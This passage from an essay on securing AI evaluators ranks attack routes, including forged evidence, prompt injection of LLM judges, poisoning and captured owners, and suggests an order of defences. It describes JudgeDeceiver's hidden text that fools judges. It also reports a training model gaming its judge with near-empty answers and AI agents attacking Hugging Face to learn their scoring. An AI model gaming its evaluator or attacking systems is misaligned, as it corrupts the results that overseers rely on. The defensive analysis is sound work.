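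They are concerned with the most advanced models, which many government departments may share. The river fund has less reason to start with training data, because its employees can read all thirty of its examples in an afternoon. The fund still depends on the company that trained the underlying model.

Figures on data breaches suggest starting with suppliers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches at organisations in 145 countries. Third parties were involved in 48% of them, up 60% on the previous year. Privilege misuse, in which people abuse access they legitimately hold, accounted for 3%, down from 7%. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of the same data, attributes 12% to insiders, but that figure includes accidents.

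The third-party share can include breaches in which an outsider broke in through a supplier's software, so it doesn't measure how often third parties are the attackers. The insider share varies by sector. Verizon attributes 22% of breaches in education to insiders, compared with 5% in manufacturing.

Others might put governance control first, because an owner can disable most of the other defences.

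### Why the published figures don't settle it

None of these sources measures attacks on evaluators directly. Verizon defines a breach as the confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised, and a false verdict may disclose no data. Its breach count would therefore leave out the World Bank staff who altered China's data, even after they confessed. Verizon's broader "incident" category includes damage to the integrity of information, so it could cover an altered verdict, but the percentages above are for breaches.

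OWASP ranks risks to applications, including leaked personal data and excessive computing bills. Three of its ten headings apply directly to routes discussed here: prompt injection (evidence), data and model poisoning (training examples) and supply chain (the deployed version). None of the ten mentions changed criteria, a false oracle or a captured owner. A token holder who votes for a false answer doesn't exploit a software flaw, so there is no reason to record the attack in a vulnerability database.

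*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not count or rank them. For models that classify or predict, it considers six attacker capabilities: control over the training data, the training labels, the model, the cases the model later receives, or the source code, and the ability to send the model questions.

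An organisation can use this list to check who has each capability. Control over later cases corresponds to the evidence route, and control over data and labels corresponds to the training examples route. An applicant who wants to rehearse needs the ability to send questions. But the taxonomy's index contains no attack on criteria, oracles or governance, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity. They also don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on its circumstances.

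### What researchers study and neglect

Al Masoud and colleagues examined 863 works on the security of AI judges and selected 45 for detailed review. Eight of the 45 describe attacks on a judge:

| What the attack changes | Works | Route |
|---|---|---|
| The text the judge reads when it gives a verdict | 6 | Evidence |
| The examples or parameters from training | 1 | Training examples |
| The scoring rubric | 1 | Evaluation weights |

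In one of the six, Maloyan and Namiot also tested attacks on the judge's system prompt, which is part of the deployed version. None of the eight deals with a false oracle, a secretly swapped model or a captured owner. The survey's list of open problems also focuses on hidden instructions, the order in which a judge reads two answers, and the length and style of an answer.

The amount of research on an attack route is a poor guide to its danger. Part of the gap between routes comes from the search method. The team combined "LLM-as-a-Judge" with words such as "security" and "reliability", so the search would probably have missed a paper about buying votes on a blockchain. Research on voting oracles and swapped models exists, but in other fields. Evidence attacks are also the easiest to study, since a researcher needs only a model and some texts, while an experiment on a captured owner would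 need a real institution.

The experiments do show how accessible evidence attacks are. Al Masoud and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver, a program that searches for hidden text that will make a judge prefer a chosen answer. Its average success rates against four openly available models were between 89% and 99%. Text developed on a small Llama model also worked against GPT-4 79% of the time and against Claude 3 Sonnet 88% of the time. Those models are now old, and newer ones resisted the simple instructions in the Wharton experiment much better. But an attacker could practise on a free model and then attack one whose inner workings only its company can see.

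The attacker may also be the model under evaluation. In another experiment in the survey, a model in training learned to submit almost nothing but near-empty answers, because its judge accepted them as correct. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently did so to learn how they were scored, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### An example with 1,000 verdicts a day

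Since the available figures don't measure the risk, an organisation has to estimate it. A simple formula is

expected corrupted verdicts a year = attacks a year × verdicts exposed × share altered

where "verdicts exposed" means those that a single attack could affect. The figures below are all invented, for an evaluator that gives 1,000 verdicts a day. A rate of 0.02 attacks a year means one every 50 years on average.

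| Attack | Attacks a year | Verdicts exposed | Share altered | Expected corrupted verdicts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged submissions | 200 | 1 | 100% | 200 |
| Captured owner, 365 days | 0.02 | 365,000 | 10% | 730 |
| Captured owner, discovered after 10 days | 0.02 | 10,000 | 10% | 20 |
| Edited prompt, discovered after half a day | 0.5 | 500 | 1% | 2.5 |
| Edited prompt, discovered after 100 days | 0.5 | 100,000 | 1% | 500 |

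The ranking depends on how long an attack goes undiscovered. Capture does more than three times as much damage as forgery if it lasts a year, but only a tenth as much if it is discovered after ten days. Each day of capture adds 0.02 × 1,000 × 10% = 2 expected corrupted verdicts a year, so capture overtakes forgery after 100 days. An edited prompt also moves up, from last place to second, as it goes undiscovered for longer.

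The average of 730 corrupted verdicts a year comes from a 2% yearly chance of a capture that corrupts 36,500. The chance of ten years without one is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so an organisation with these risks would probably find up to 2,000 forgeries and no capture in ten years of records. Going by those records alone, it would spend everything on preventing forgery, even though capture corrupts more verdicts on average.

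The formula also gives every verdict the same value. A forger attacks the case they have, but a captured owner can wait for the most valuable ones. If the owner alters only 0.1% of verdicts, the expected number falls from 730 to 7.3 a year. If each of those is worth 100 times as much as an ordinary verdict, the loss is the same, but the tampering would be much harder to notice.

Finally, the formula leaves out the possibility of reversing corrupted verdicts. An organisation that could reverse nine in ten of them would permanently lose only a tenth as much as one that could reverse none. This is a reason to delay payment after a verdict, whichever route the attacker uses.

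### Does governance control come first?

The main argument for ranking governance control first is that whoever captures the owner can carry out every other attack, by ordering new weights, choosing the annotators, appointing the inspector, replacing the model and supplying false records. The counterargument is that anyone with an application form can forge evidence, without holding office or needing money or accomplices, and that this must happen far more often than capture of the owner.

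With the invented figures, a captured owner does far more damage by delaying discovery than by opening another attack route. Suppose the owner cancels the audits of evidence, and forgery doubles for a year as a result. That adds 200 forged submissions in a year of capture, but only 0.02 × 200 = 4 a year on average. Now suppose the owner uses the same power to dismiss the people who would have discovered the capture, so that it lasts 365 days instead of ten. That adds 710 corrupted verdicts a year.

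Governance control therefore ranks first only where the owner can prevent discovery. An outside auditor with secure access could change the ranking. If the auditor visits every 90 days and always recognises a capture, a capture that begins at a random time lasts 45 days on average. The expected damage then falls from 730 corrupted verdicts a year to 90, less than half the expected damage from forgery.

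Real auditors will miss some captures, especially if the owner alters only a few verdicts. But an owner usually needs helpers, and any of them may reveal the capture, as the World Bank's staff did after the director left.

Forgery's advantage in numbers is also limited, because many forged applications would have lost anyway and others may fail even with invented data. If only a quarter of the 200 forgeries change a verdict, the expected number of changed verdicts falls to 50, and capture overtakes forgery after 25 days.

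### Cases nobody has discovered

All these estimates rest on cases that somebody discovered. Suppose there are 100 forgeries and 10 captures, and people discover half the forgeries but only one of the captures. The public record then contains 50 forgeries and one capture, so forgery looks 50 times as common as capture when it is really 10 times as common.

The documented cases also come from unusually open settings. Researchers could search arXiv for hidden text, traders could inspect votes on a blockchain, and a weather association could compare public readings. The World Bank is an exception, since its records were opened only when it hired a law firm. Grant funds and arbitration bodies publish much less, so the shortage of known attacks on their evaluators is weak evidence that there have been none.

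The victim of an intrusion may not notice it. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic could contact had detected nothing until the company told them. These cases were failures of testing, not attacks on an evaluator.

An organisation can estimate how many attacks it is missing if it has two separate ways to find the same kind of attack. Suppose audits find 20 forged submissions, tips from the public expose 15, and five appear on both lists. The tips exposed a quarter of the forgeries that the audits found. If they also exposed a quarter of all forgeries, there were about 15 / 0.25 = 60 in total. The two methods found 30 different forgeries between them, so about 30 remain hidden. The true number is higher if both methods tend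 to catch the same clumsy forgers.

This doesn't work for capture, which is too rare to count. An organisation can instead stage a harmless attack to measure its time to discovery, replacing the most important guess in the formula. An outside auditor could arrange an unauthorised change to one weight in a test copy of the evaluator, without telling the staff who monitor it, and record how long they take to notice.

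### An order of defences

OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to limit what it can do when that happens. For an evaluator, this means a single verdict should not be enough to release money. After that, the order in which attack routes matter depends on the size of the evaluator.

The river fund judges 200 applications a year in one round. If 2% of them are forged and every forgery succeeds, four verdicts a year are corrupted. If the board is captured once every 50 years on average, and each capture alters 10% of a year's verdicts, the average is 0.4 corrupted verdicts a year. The fund should therefore start with a few measures that cost almost nothing, then deal with evidence, and then with governance.

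| Order | Small fund, 200 verdicts a year | Large evaluator, 1,000 verdicts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish the weights in advance and store a full record of each verdict | Give the logs and the power to audit to someone the owner can't dismiss |
| 2 | Audit half the winners and delay payment | Require independent keyholders, two approvals and a test on fixed cases for every change |
| 3 | Get readings and reports on past projects from independent sources | Verify the running version and rerun a sample of real cases |
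| 4 | Have two people approve any change to the prompt or examples | Audit evidence, mainly among winners, and check who controls each data source and oracle |
| 5 | Add outside keyholders | Trace the training examples and compare verdicts with a separately trained model |

The fund's order reflects time and money as well as risk. Publishing weights and saving files takes a few hours, and without those records an auditor has nothing to check. Outside keyholders come last because the expected loss from capture is smaller, but they cost 4,000 euros, so the fund may well decide to pay for them in the first year.

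A fund can also have several different models mark its finalists. Al Masoud and colleagues describe tests by Maloyan and Namiot in which attackers got past single defences between 32% and 67% of the time. Committees of seven different models cut the success rate of attacks to between 10% and 19% at best. Marking 20 finalists with a committee of seven takes only 140 runs. A large evaluator that gives 1,000 verdicts a day would need 7,000 runs a day, so it might reserve the committee for its most valuable cases. A committee does not protect against a false reading that all seven models receive.

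For the large evaluator, independent logs and audits come first because they shorten every attack by an insider or owner. Controls on changes come next, since a single edit can affect 1,000 verdicts a day. Random audits of evidence rank lower than they do for the fund because they find so little for the work they take. If 200 of 365,000 submissions are forged, an auditor has to check about 5,500 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Each check is more useful if auditors concentrate on winners.

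Training examples come last in both columns because there is still little evidence that outsiders can corrupt a judge by poisoning them, and because the defences are underdeveloped. Poisoning could still be harmful, and an organisation that lets outsiders write and mark its examples should move this check to the top.

The number of verdicts is only a rough guide to which column applies. An agency that awards 19 large tenders issues fewer verdicts than the river fund, but each is valuable enough to make capturing the evaluator's owner worthwhile. Such an agency should follow the order for a large evaluator, and it can also audit every winner.
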